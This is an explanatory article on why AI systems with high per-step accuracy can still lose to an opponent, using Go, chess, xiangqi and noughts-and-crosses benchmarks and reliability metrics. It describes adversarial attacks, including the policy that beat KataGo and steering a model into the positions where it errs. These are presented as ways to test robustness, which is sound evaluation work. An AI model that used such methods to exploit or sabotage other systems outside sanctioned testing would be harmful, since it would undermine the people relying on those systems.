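# When an AI system's steps are good on average and a strong adversary still beats it

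## How good steps can end in a lost game

Many AI systems work in steps, such as a chess program's moves, a software agent's tool calls or a chatbot's replies. Developers often judge such a system by an average over its steps, for example the share of its moves that match the best move. A system can have a very high average and still lose almost every time to one particular opponent. Perhaps the clearest case comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it was running at settings that made it superhuman.

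A step is one move, action or reply by the system under test. The outcome is whether the system wins the game, completes the task or resists the attack. A per-step score is any measure of quality averaged over steps. An adversary is an opponent that chooses its actions to make this particular system fail. The Go attacker is an adversary in this sense even though it plays badly, while a grandmaster who simply plays good chess is not.

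*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between steps and outcomes for language models. It defines step accuracy as the share of cases in which a model gets from one state to the next correctly, whether or not the earlier state was correct, and task accuracy as the share in which the model reaches a given step without a mistake. A single early mistake therefore counts as one wrong step in step accuracy, but in task accuracy the run counts as a failure from that step onward.

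A blunder is a step that by itself turns a won or level position into a lost one, or a safe run into a failed one. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use a slightly wider definition for chess that also counts turning a win into a draw. They could apply it exactly because they used only positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. For positions with more pieces, researchers have to rely on estimates. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points or more.

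Estimates can mislead when they measure how far an evaluation swings but not whether the swing changes who is winning. ChessBase's *Grandmaster blunders* gives an example from a game between Aronian and Ding. In a completely lost position, Aronian played a move that took the engine's evaluation from −50 to −1000, and Ding's safe reply brought it back to −53. A count of large swings would class both moves as major blunders, though Ding was winning throughout.

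Three effects can make a system lose even when its steps are good on average. In compounding, small chances of error add up over many steps. In punishing, an opponent keeps the advantage a blunder gives it and goes on to win. In steering, an opponent leads the system into the situations where it errs.

### Compounding: small chances of error add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^n, which falls to a given level s when n = ln(s)/ln(p).

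| Chance that a step is correct | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Success falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 steps |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that a system that gets 99% of steps right can expect to fail after about 100 steps. (This is the mean number of steps up to the first mistake; the 69 in the table is the median.) In many fields, a score of 99% would count as solving the benchmark. Sinha and colleagues stress the hopeful side of the same arithmetic, which is that going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

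The formula is a crude model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call it only a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, because agents can recover from mistakes and one mistake can change the odds of the next.

Errors can compound over many steps even without an opponent, but when there is no opponent, engineers can sometimes prevent this. Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that needs more than a million moves, with one move per call. For each move, they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. Their system finished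 the puzzle without an error. The method depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step, which is much easier to achieve when no opponent is choosing the steps to be difficult.

### Punishing: what the opponent hands back

A mistake does not always lose the game, because the opponent can make one too. In games without chance, such as chess and Go, there is an exact way to track these mistakes.

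Score the result for the system as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Every position then has a value, namely the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there on. Write v₀ for the value at the start, v₁ for the value after the first move by either side, and so on up to v_T, which is the final result. Then

v_T = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_T − v_{T−1}),

because everything between the two ends cancels. Now sort the brackets by who made the move. The system's own moves can only lower the value or leave it alone, since the value already supposes the best move available. The opponent's moves can only raise it, from the system's side, or leave it alone, for the same reason. So

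final result = starting value − value lost by the system's errors + value the opponent hands back.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses the same cancelling sum to divide credit among a learning agent's actions. Its values are averages under a given way of playing, while the values above assume perfect play, but the sum works the same way. The paper also shows that when chance is involved, as in card games, the sum is correct only with an added term for luck.

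A per-step score computed from the system's moves counts the system's errors but not its opponent's, and the result depends on both. Suppose the system blunders once in 40 moves in a level game, and the blunder reduces the value of its position from ½ (a draw) to 0 (a loss). If the opponent misses the chance, the system regains the ½ and draws (½ − ½ + ½). If the opponent takes the chance and makes no mistake afterwards, the system loses (½ − ½ + 0). The per-step score is the same in both games, because 39 of the system's 40 moves were correct in each.

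Lost positions also inflate the loser's per-step score. No move can make a lost position worse, so after a losing blunder every move counts as correct unless the opponent blunders back. A program whose only blunder loses the game on move 10 still scores 97.5% if it plays aimlessly until move 40. Anderson and colleagues left lost positions out of their data because nobody can blunder in them.

Over many games, the opponent becomes a large part of the explanation for the losses. Suppose a player makes 40 moves in a game and has an independent 2% chance of blundering on each one.

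- An opponent who punishes every blunder leaves the player unbeaten in 0.98^40 of games, which is 44.6%.
- An opponent who misses nine blunders in ten, and so hands the value straight back, leaves only 0.2% of moves doing lasting damage. The player is unbeaten in 0.998^40 of games, or 92.3%.

The player's per-step score is 98% in both cases. The 2% error rate is invented but realistic. Joe Doliner ran a chess engine over almost 5 million moves from rated games and found 67,175 errors worth two pawns or more, about 1.3% of moves, according to Slashdot's *When Chess Players Blunder*.

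One reason opponents miss so much is that the position after a blunder can be hard to play for the side that has just gained from it. Anderson and colleagues note that it may contain many ways to go wrong, in which case the opponent may well blunder too. A win rate therefore depends partly on the opponent. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) addressed this in its Chinese chess benchmark by using a strong engine as the opponent, so that models could not win through the defender's blunders.

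### Steering: choosing where the system has to play

A strong opponent can punish blunders without knowing anything about the player who makes them. In the calculation above, blunders occur at random, with a 2% chance on each move, but an adversary can also provoke them.

Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of trap position, where it always blunders. Against ordinary opponents, this position arises once in 2,000 moves, so the program plays 99.95% of its moves correctly. Even if every blunder lost the game, the program would avoid losing 95% of 100-move games (0.9995^100). If an adversary learns to force the trap at move 100, the program loses every game, even though it still plays 99 of its 100 moves correctly.

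The score has fallen by less than one percentage point, while the survival rate has fallen from 95% to zero. Making the trap rarer would not help much. If ordinary opponents reached it once in 10,000 moves, the program would score 99.99% and survive 99% of ordinary games, but the adversary would still win every game it played. Voting would not help either, because the program's most likely answer inside the trap is wrong. When the chance of a correct answer is below one half, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

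*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that search traps, positions where a wrong move gives the opponent a relatively simple winning strategy, are abundant even in grandmaster chess. Anderson and colleagues measured how strongly human errors depend on the position. They defined a position's blunder potential as the share of legal moves that are blunders. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200, who are ordinary amateurs, did at 0.3. An opponent who can choose the position can therefore affect the error rate more than a 1,500-point difference in rating does.

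*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) describes a 1992 thesis that proposed "speculative play" for game-playing programs. The program predicts how a fallible opponent will reply and chooses its moves accordingly, even when theory ranks another move as high or higher. For example, if two moves both lead to a draw with correct play, it makes sense to choose the one after which the opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

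*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) explains how an agent's failure rate depends on the weight given to each starting condition. Let P(x) be how often condition x comes up in the test and f(x) the chance that the agent fails from there. The ordinary failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all conditions. An adversary who knows f does best by always choosing the x where f is largest, so its success rate is the maximum of f, not the average. In the trap example, the average is 0.05% per move and the maximum is 100%.

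An average weights each situation by how often it occurs in the test. An adversary can change those frequencies, so a good average is little evidence of how the system will perform against one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite an extreme case from earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a classifier that was wrong on fewer than one test example in 100 million.

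### What an adversary needs

Not every rare error is dangerous, because an adversary has to find the weakness, reach it, and turn the error into a loss, and it can fail at any of the three.

Finding a weak spot may take more resources than exploiting it. Perfect play at Go is out of reach, so any Go program must have weak spots, but training a program against itself tends to remove the ones that are easy to find. KataGo's attackers could not see its network's weights, but they could run the network on any position and had computing power for the search. An adversary's attack budget is the number of attempts, the computing power and the access it can use. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore use the computing power needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness.

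How common an error is and how easy it is to find are different things. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow argues this in a passage of their paper where he disagrees with his colleagues. He suggests that when there is an attacker, how common errors are matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeat reliably and carry over from one model to another. His example is an attack on image classifiers that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. The images it can produce make up a mathematically zero share of all possible images, yet they very probably cause a mistake on most undefended models.

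Whether an adversary can reach a weakness depends on the rules and on how much control the adversary has. The Go attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. A spammer can write almost anything, but the message still has to contain the advertisement. The trap example rests on the assumption that the adversary can force the position every time. An adversary who could force it in only a third of games would win about a third of them.

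After reaching a winning position, the adversary still has to win the game. A simple winning line helps, as in a search trap, because an attacker built to exploit one weakness may otherwise play poorly. An adversary that forced the program into the trap in every game, but failed to win from nine in ten of the resulting positions, would win only one game in ten.

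## Average move quality in chess and small solved games

Chess engines are far stronger than any human, so they can grade every move of a game. An engine evaluates each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A move's centipawn loss is the amount by which it lowers the engine's evaluation of the player's position, or zero if the evaluation rises. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) cap the loss at 1,000. They regard a move with a loss below 10 as about as good as the engine's own choice, one with a loss of 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and one with a loss far above 100 as a blunder.

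Researchers derive two other scores from the same evaluations. The best-move rate is the share of moves that match the engine's first choice. The blunder rate is the share of moves that lower the player's estimated chance of winning by more than some threshold. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, take their estimate from the chess website Lichess:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

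They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* used a threshold of ten points, so blunder rates from different papers are often not comparable. From a level position, a move has to lose about 380 centipawns to count as a 30-point blunder, and a move that loses 800 takes the player's chance from 50% to 5%. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, losing 800 centipawns falls just short of a blunder, because the chance drops only from 97.5% to 67.6%.

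### What the average removes

Suppose two players each make 40 moves. A steady player loses 20 centipawns on every move, while an erratic player loses 800 on one move and nothing on the other 39. Both lose 800 in total, an average of 20 per move.

| Measure | Steady player | Erratic player |
|---|---|---|
| Average centipawn loss | 20 | 20 |
| Best-move rate | 0% | 97.5% |
| Blunder rate, if positions are level | 0% | 2.5% |
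| Tail average over the worst 5% of moves | 20 | 400 |

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean loss over a player's worst moves, here the worst 5%. For 40 moves, that is two moves, so the erratic player's tail average is (800 + 0)/2 = 400. The best-move rate, by contrast, makes the erratic player look much stronger.

Which of the two players does better depends on the opponent. Centipawn losses roughly add up, so against an opponent who never errs, both would be about eight pawns down by move 40. If the opponent also loses about 20 centipawns a move, the steady player's game stays level. The erratic player probably still loses if the bad move comes early, since an opponent eight pawns ahead can make many small errors without losing the lead.

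The tail average is also limited because it still weights positions by how often they occur in the test. The trap program described earlier errs once in 2,000 moves against ordinary opponents. If that error loses 1,000 centipawns and every other move loses none, the program's average loss is 0.5 centipawns and its tail average over the worst 5% of moves is only 10. Both numbers are consistent with excellent play, yet an adversary who can force the trap wins every game. Averaging over the worst 0.05% instead would give 1,000, but a tester would need many thousands of moves to estimate it and would have to know in advance to examine so small a fraction.

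### LLM Chess

LLM Chess is a December 2025 benchmark in which language models play whole games. In the first stage, more than 50 models each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. In the second, a few of the best played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. LLM Chess rates the engine's lowest level at about 250 Elo (a scale that predicts results between players) and adds 125 for each further level. These ratings are on the Chess.com scale, where the average player has 611.

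At each turn a model can request the board, request the list of legal moves, or make a move. It gets no record of earlier moves. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw, which counts as half a win.

The results for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, show how the per-move measures relate to the scores.

| o4-mini's reasoning effort | Best-move rate | Blunder rate | Score against the random mover | Score against the engine's lowest level |
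|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.8% | 11.2% | 70.9% (74 games) | 30.3% (33 games) |
| Medium | 19.5% | 4.2% | 84.3% (159 games) | 53.8% (40 games) |

At medium effort, o4-mini blundered about once in 24 moves, yet it lost none of its 159 games against the random mover and dropped points only in draws. Against a very weak engine, it scored roughly even. The gap seems mostly due to the engine exploiting blunders, since a random mover seldom finds the reply that does so. Some of it may also come from scoring, because Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts as losses in the engine games but excluded them from the random-mover games.

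Fewer blunders also do not always bring many more wins. When the researchers added the list of earlier moves to the prompt, o4-mini's blunder rate at low effort fell from 11.2% to 1.6%, but its score against the random mover rose only from 73.3% to 76.7%, over 30 games. It was probably losing points through draws rather than blunders. In the larger set of 74 games, it drew more than half, by stalemate, by running out of material to give checkmate, or by reaching the move limit. A model can move its pieces back and forth in a won position until the limit without any single move counting as a blunder. Language models show a similar weakness in Chinese chess endgames, where they find the right first move and then fail to win. o4-mini's score rose much more, to 96.7%, when the prompt instead supplied the board and the legal moves, and making a move was the only action left.

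Illegal moves further complicate the comparison because LLM Chess's blunder rates cover only the moves a model actually makes, not its failures to move. A model forfeits the game if it fails three times to give a valid action or uses up ten turns without moving. Among models without special training for reasoning that scored above zero, 71.9% of games ended in such a failure and only 2.8% in checkmate by the random mover. For reasoning models, the figures were 24.4% and zero. Another 35 models forfeited every game.

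Pleiss and colleagues instead give an illegal move the maximum loss of 1,000. In well-known opening positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave a legal move 97% of the time. Its average loss was 26 over the legal moves and 56 over all moves, so the 3% that were illegal accounted for more than half of the overall average. Its average loss over the worst 5% of moves must have been at least 600. If every move carried the same 3% risk and the first illegal move lost the game, the model would get through 40 moves without losing this way in only about 30% of its games. An adversary could lower that further by aiming for positions where illegal moves are more likely.

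### Ratings, and what they average over

The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, had an Elo rating of 758. This rating is an average over opponents, and it fits the individual results badly. The Elo formula implies a score of about 94% against the engine's lowest level, where o3 scored 82%, and 46% against the level rated 750, where it scored 72%. Timeouts are one possible explanation for the 82%, because a timeout counts the same against any opponent. Against the level rated 1375, o3 scored 3%.

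Ratings from October 2026 are much higher, but they use the Lichess scale, so their difference from o3's 758 does not measure progress. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight engines. They estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 1822 for the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna. Queen, a small model that the researchers built around a chess network, reached 2697. The median grandmaster's Lichess rating is 2730.

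The same paper reports per-move results on 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by ten points or more. It also checks every move in the line of play that each model predicts.

| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
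| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% |

The measures put the models in the same order, which supports the use of per-move scores, but those scores are a much poorer guide to how far apart the models are. Queen leads Gemini by eight points on the first move and by fewer than four on the whole line, yet its rating is almost 500 points higher, which predicts a score of about 95% against Gemini. The order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain. The formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives a margin of error of at least 120 rating points either way for 32 games.

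### Noughts and crosses

In small games, a program can work out the exact result of every move, so a per-move score doesn't depend on an engine's estimate. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has 5,478 reachable positions and is a draw with perfect play. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to choose the best move in single positions. In October 2026 they reported how it did in complete games against opponents that included much larger commercial models.

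The trained model chose a minimax-optimal move in 77% of its turns in completed games, meaning the best move if both sides play perfectly afterward. It drew all 16 games against one mid-tier commercial model. It lost 84 of its 154 arena games, all to stronger commercial models and none by forfeit. The untrained version forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal moves.

A player in noughts and crosses makes at most five moves. If the model's 23% error rate applied independently to each move and every error lost the game, it would get through four moves safely only 35% of the time, and 16 draws in a row would be close to impossible. So either the mid-tier opponent failed to exploit the model's errors, or the model made few serious errors in the positions it faced. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a model with a per-move score of 77%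 can avoid losing to one opponent and still lose heavily to others.

The 77% is also hard to interpret. Nagar and Tan prefer faster wins and slower losses, so they count a move that wins in three turns instead of one as an error, although it does not change the result. Easy positions, however, raise the score. In their tests on single positions, when at most two moves were available, a player choosing legal moves at random would be right 76% of the time, and the trained model was right 83% of the time. Where exactly one move was best, the model found it 62% of the time.

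Nagar and Tan also tested the trained model on pairs of rotated or reflected boards, which are equivalent positions in noughts and crosses. The model chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. They did not build an adversary to exploit this, but one that knew which orientation the model handles badly could often steer the game there without weakening its own position, since every opening has its rotations and reflections.

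### A perfect player is not an adversary

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý reported a case where an imperfect opponent was a harder test than a perfect one, in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. They had nine language models play 100 games of noughts and crosses against each of three opponents: a random mover, a perfect player, and a search program that estimates the value of moves from 1,000 simulated games and sometimes gets them wrong. The results for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were as follows.

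| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses on the board | Illegal or malformed moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 83 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Search program | 0 | 68 | 9 | 23 |
| Perfect player | 0 | 80 | 12 | 8 |

GPT-OSS drew 12 fewer games against the weaker opponent. It lost slightly less often on the board, and the whole deficit came from moves that the program could not accept. With 100 games per opponent, the gap in draws might just about be chance, but the gap between 23 failures and 8 probably is not. Rada and Lisý suggest that the search program's occasional errors led to positions that were rare in the model's training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The random mover must also have produced odd positions, yet it caused only seven failures, though those games may have ended sooner because the model was winning them. GPT-OSS was the clear exception, as the other eight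 models showed no systematic difference between the two stronger opponents.

Even one exception is useful, because it shows that perfect play doesn't include trying to provoke blunders. A perfect player never gives away the value of its position, so it punishes every blunder, but in a drawn position it treats all moves that keep the draw as equally good. The perfect player in these tests chose among equal moves at random. Suppose there are three such moves, and a model always answers two of them correctly but goes wrong half the time after the third. The perfect player wins one game in six from there, while an adversary who uses the speculative play described earlier, always choosing the third move, wins one in two.

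A perfect opponent can also hide a model's weakness by never letting the game reach positions that would expose it. Rada and Lisý's results for Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, include an example that they do not discuss. From their starting position, the player who moves second can always win. Against the perfect player, GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 99.3% of the time and won 49 of the 50 games that it could have won. Against the random mover, it lost 12 games in 100, while four of the nine models won all of theirs. When GPT-5 mini moved first against the perfect player, every position it faced was already lost, so those positions did not count towards its score. When it moved first against the random mover, its opponent's mistakes must often have given it a winning position, and it apparently failed to win from some of them. Its 99.3% therefore came from a narrower set of positions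 than it would meet against weaker opponents.

### The case for centipawn loss

Pleiss and colleagues take the opposite view in a paper first released in January 2026. They argue that outcomes are too coarse a measure, because a player who reasons soundly but imperfectly and one who moves almost at random can both lose. They also object to measuring moves by the change in winning chances, since those chances barely change once a position is decided. Even then, centipawn loss still distinguishes a 15-centipawn error from a 300-centipawn one.

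Rada and Lisý had three leading models play Connect Four, and each won all ten games against a random mover and lost all ten against a search program, so win counts can't distinguish the three models. Game results are also expensive to collect. A full game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15, according to Bhaskar and colleagues, and it yields only one result but dozens of moves to grade.

Pleiss and colleagues also measured the quality of individual moves in positions that no ordinary game would reach. They gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces placed at random. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 9 centipawns per move in the openings, 70 after random moves and 287 on the random boards, where 12% of its moves were illegal. An average over ordinary games would mostly miss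 the random boards, but the separate averages suggest which kinds of position an opponent might want to steer toward.

The random boards are weaker evidence about whether steering would succeed. They may be harder for any player, and the side to move was in check in 54% of them, which made illegal moves much more common. An opponent in a real game could not reach most of these boards. Pleiss and colleagues also acknowledge that centipawn loss depends on how unbalanced a position already is, and that an engine can miss long-term weaknesses. Their argument is strongest for their own question of how well models choose moves in unfamiliar positions, because single positions have no outcome to measure.

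Centipawn loss is better than game results for comparing weak systems that all lose, and for locating the positions where a system errs. It is best reported with a tail average and separate figures for each kind of position. Testing whether a system will lose still requires games against a strong opponent who punishes errors and, if somebody may be trying to beat that particular system, against an adversary who searches for its errors.

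## Chinese chess endgames where models find the first move and fail to win

XiangqiBench, which Chai and colleagues released in October 2026, tests language models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which each side tries to checkmate the other's general. The model starts from a position that it can win by force and has to deliver checkmate against a strong engine. For each game, the benchmark compares the model's first move with the engine's choice and records whether the model wins.

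The test covered 12 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model played 119 positions three times in each of two settings, for a total of 8,568 games.

### How the test works

The positions are puzzles from classical Chinese treatises. The model plays Red, moves first, and can force checkmate. Old books contain copying errors and overlooked defences, so Chai and colleagues tested each position with Pikafish, a strong open-source xiangqi engine, rather than rely on the printed solutions. They ran the engine briefly, usually for 0.8 seconds, and included the position if it reported a forced mate. Pikafish could not load two positions, so they tested those with a search limited to moves that give check. They also checked all 119 positions by hand, though they did not formally prove every mate.

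The reference move is the engine's preferred first move, and a position's mate distance is the length of the mate the engine reported. Mate distances range from two to six moves, with a median of five, so in a typical position Red has to find four more moves after the first.

In 106 of the positions, Black would also have a forced mate if it were Black's turn. Red has to keep making threats that Black must answer, because a single move without such a threat can lose a won position.

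Pikafish also plays Black. Red wins by checkmating Black or leaving it without a legal move, which counts as a loss in xiangqi. A side that gives check endlessly also loses. The model fails if it is still playing after 20 moves by each side, or if it resigns, repeats the position three times or makes too many illegal moves.

A much simpler program defended in the two positions that Pikafish could not load. Those positions accounted for 39 of the 178 wins in the main setting, and some of those wins happened because the simpler program kept giving check. Without the two positions, the average win rate would drop from 4.2% to 3.3%.

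In the main setting, the model sees the board and a list of legal moves after every move, and it can try out lines of play on a copy of the board. In the restricted setting, it sees the board once and must then track the position from the moves. The average win rate there was only 1.8%, but much of the drop probably comes from an error in the prompt rather than from the missing board. The prompt mistakenly described the normal starting position of a full game, and 70% of the illegal first moves would have been legal only from that position.

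Chai and colleagues later reran the two strongest models with a corrected prompt, on positions each model had won before. Without board updates or tools, Gemini won 41.7% of these games, compared with 20.0% in the original restricted setting. GPT-5.5 won 38.1%, compared with 9.5%. The figures below come from the main setting unless stated otherwise.

### From the first move to the result

The models played the reference move first in 26.1% of games, while a player choosing legal moves at random would do so in 3.3%. They won only 13.9% of the games that began this way.

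| Model | Games that began with the reference move | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |
| All 12 models | 26.1% | 4.2% |

On the first move, Gemini and GPT-5.5 look almost equally strong, but Gemini won more than twice as many games.

Some positions may have more than one winning first move, in which case the 26.1% understates how often the models found one. The models won 0.8% of the games that they began with a move other than the reference move. If they were as good at finishing after a winning alternative as after the reference move, about one in 18 of their other first moves was a winning one, and the share of winning first moves rises only from 26% to about 30%.

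If Red needs four more moves and gets each right with probability p, a 13.9% success rate implies p⁴ = 0.139, so p is about 61%. This figure is rough because it pools models of very different strength. Gemini began about 161 games with the reference move and won 79 games in total, so it won at most 49% of those 161, and its p is at most 84%. For the ten models other than Gemini and GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives a win rate of at most 8% after the reference move and a p of at most 54%.

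The 61% figure also pools positions, so it may not be the model's chance of playing the right move in any one of them. A model that played 13.9% of the positions perfectly and blundered on its second move in all the others would produce the same figure.

The success rate falls steeply as the mate gets longer. The table leaves out the only mate-in-two position and includes the expected success rate of a player with a 50% chance of getting each move right.

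| Mate in | Games won, average of 12 models | Even chance on every move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The match is surprisingly close, but it doesn't show that the models had an even chance on each move. They found a good first move much less than half the time, and the average combines Gemini's 22.1% with the results of two models that each won one game out of 357. Each move may also be harder in longer puzzles. Chai and colleagues offer compounding errors as one explanation for the decline, but call it incomplete because errors are not independent and the wins cluster on particular positions.

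Punishing also contributes heavily to these failures. Of the games that the models failed to win, 78% ended before Red could have completed the mate. In 81 positions, Black threatens checkmate on its next move, and 24% of the games from these positions ended on that move because the model's first move did not stop the threat. Where Black had a forced mate in reserve, 82% of failures were defeats on the board, compared with 28% in the 13 positions where it did not. Steering matters less here because Pikafish is a strong opponent but not an adversary.

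### Winning once and winning every time

Because each model played every position three times, the results also show how repeatable its wins were. Two standard measures of this are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be reliable. Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

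Suppose a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula is the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If the true chance of success on the task is p, all k attempts in a group succeed with probability p^k, so the estimate is right on average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives this proof and the matching one for pass@k.

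With few attempts, using the measured success rate c/n as p in p^k or 1 − (1 − p)^k makes pass^k too high on average and pass@k too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out this error for pass@k. In three attempts each, Gemini won 20 positions once, 19 twice and 7 three times. The correct estimates are 38.7% for pass@3 (46 of 119 positions) and 5.9% for pass^3 (7 of 119), while using c/n gives 33.1% and 11.2%.

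Gemini's apparent skill at these endgames therefore depends on the measure. It won well over a third of them at least once in three tries, but only one in 17 on all three.

If Gemini had a 22.1% chance of winning from every position, its pass@3 would be 52.7% and its pass^3 would be 1.1%. Its actual pass@3 is lower and its pass^3 is higher, as happens when some positions are much easier for it than others. Repeated wins on easy positions raise pass^3, while repeated failures on hard ones lower pass@3. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate to the power k. A large gap between the two suggests that the attempts do not all share one success rate.

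A simple model fits the results well. In it, Gemini has an even chance of winning each of 53 positions and no chance of winning the other 66.

| Wins in three games | Actual number of positions | Expected if all are equally hard | Expected with 53 even chances and 66 hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 56 | 73 |
| 1 | 20 | 48 | 20 |
| 2 | 19 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The numbers 53 and 66 were chosen to fit, so the close match is weak evidence for exactly two groups, and a smoother spread of difficulty might fit as well. The match is much stronger evidence that the positions differ in difficulty. Chai and colleagues calculate that Gemini won 57% of its games on the 46 positions it won at least once. This probably slightly overestimates its chances on positions it can win, because it leaves out those where Gemini failed all three times through bad luck.

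Gemini would beat an opponent defending a randomly chosen position 22.1% of the time. An opponent who knew Gemini's record and could choose the position would pick one of the 73 that Gemini never won, and would almost never lose. The average doesn't show how well this kind of steering would work.

Two of the weaker models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, each won a single position in all three games and never won any other, so each averages 0.8%. Five models did not win any position three times. Pass^3 is also unstable in a test of this size. When Chai and colleagues drew random sets of ten positions, Gemini's pass^3 was zero in about half of them.

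### Lines that the models tried in advance

The tool for trying out moves only checks that they are legal and shows the resulting position, so the models have to write the moves for both sides. The tool's records therefore give some idea of what the models expected their opponent to do.

Of 6,749 lines that the tool accepted for checking, 32.3% stopped at an illegal move. Among one-move lines, 96.3% were legal throughout, compared with 47.6% of lines of three or four moves (counting both sides) and 37.4% of lines of five to eight. If every move had been as reliable as those in one-move lines, about 86% of four-move lines would have been legal. The models may lose track of a position that exists only in their own text. But part of the difference again comes from pooling results across models, because GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, wrote nearly half of the one-move lines.

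In 1,677 cases, a model checked a legal line and then played its first move in the game. Pikafish's reply differed from the one in the line in 49.3% of them. The reply the model expected may have been equally good, but the rest of the line no longer applied. A mate in five involves four replies by Black. If a model predicted each one correctly half the time, a plan made on the first move would hold to the end in only about 6% of games. In the rest, the model would have to work out the mate again along the way.

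The tool still seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. In the rerun with the corrected prompt, removing it lowered Gemini's win rate from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%. With only about 20 positions per model, Gemini's drop could be chance. When the models received no automatic board updates, both did slightly better without the tools.

In the original games, a software fault wrongly reported to the models that no move gave check, even when it gave checkmate. In the rerun, with the fault repaired, the two models won no more often on the same positions than before. This comparison is biased because the researchers had picked positions on which the models had already succeeded, but it gives no sign that the fault caused the low win rates.

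### Comparison with Western chess

First-move scores are common because they are easy to collect. *Chess Puzzles* (2025, updated October 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, requires only the best next move in each of 100 positions, which usually takes a single request to the model. Each position has one best move, which largely avoids the problem of several moves being good, but the benchmark does not test whether the model could go on to win.

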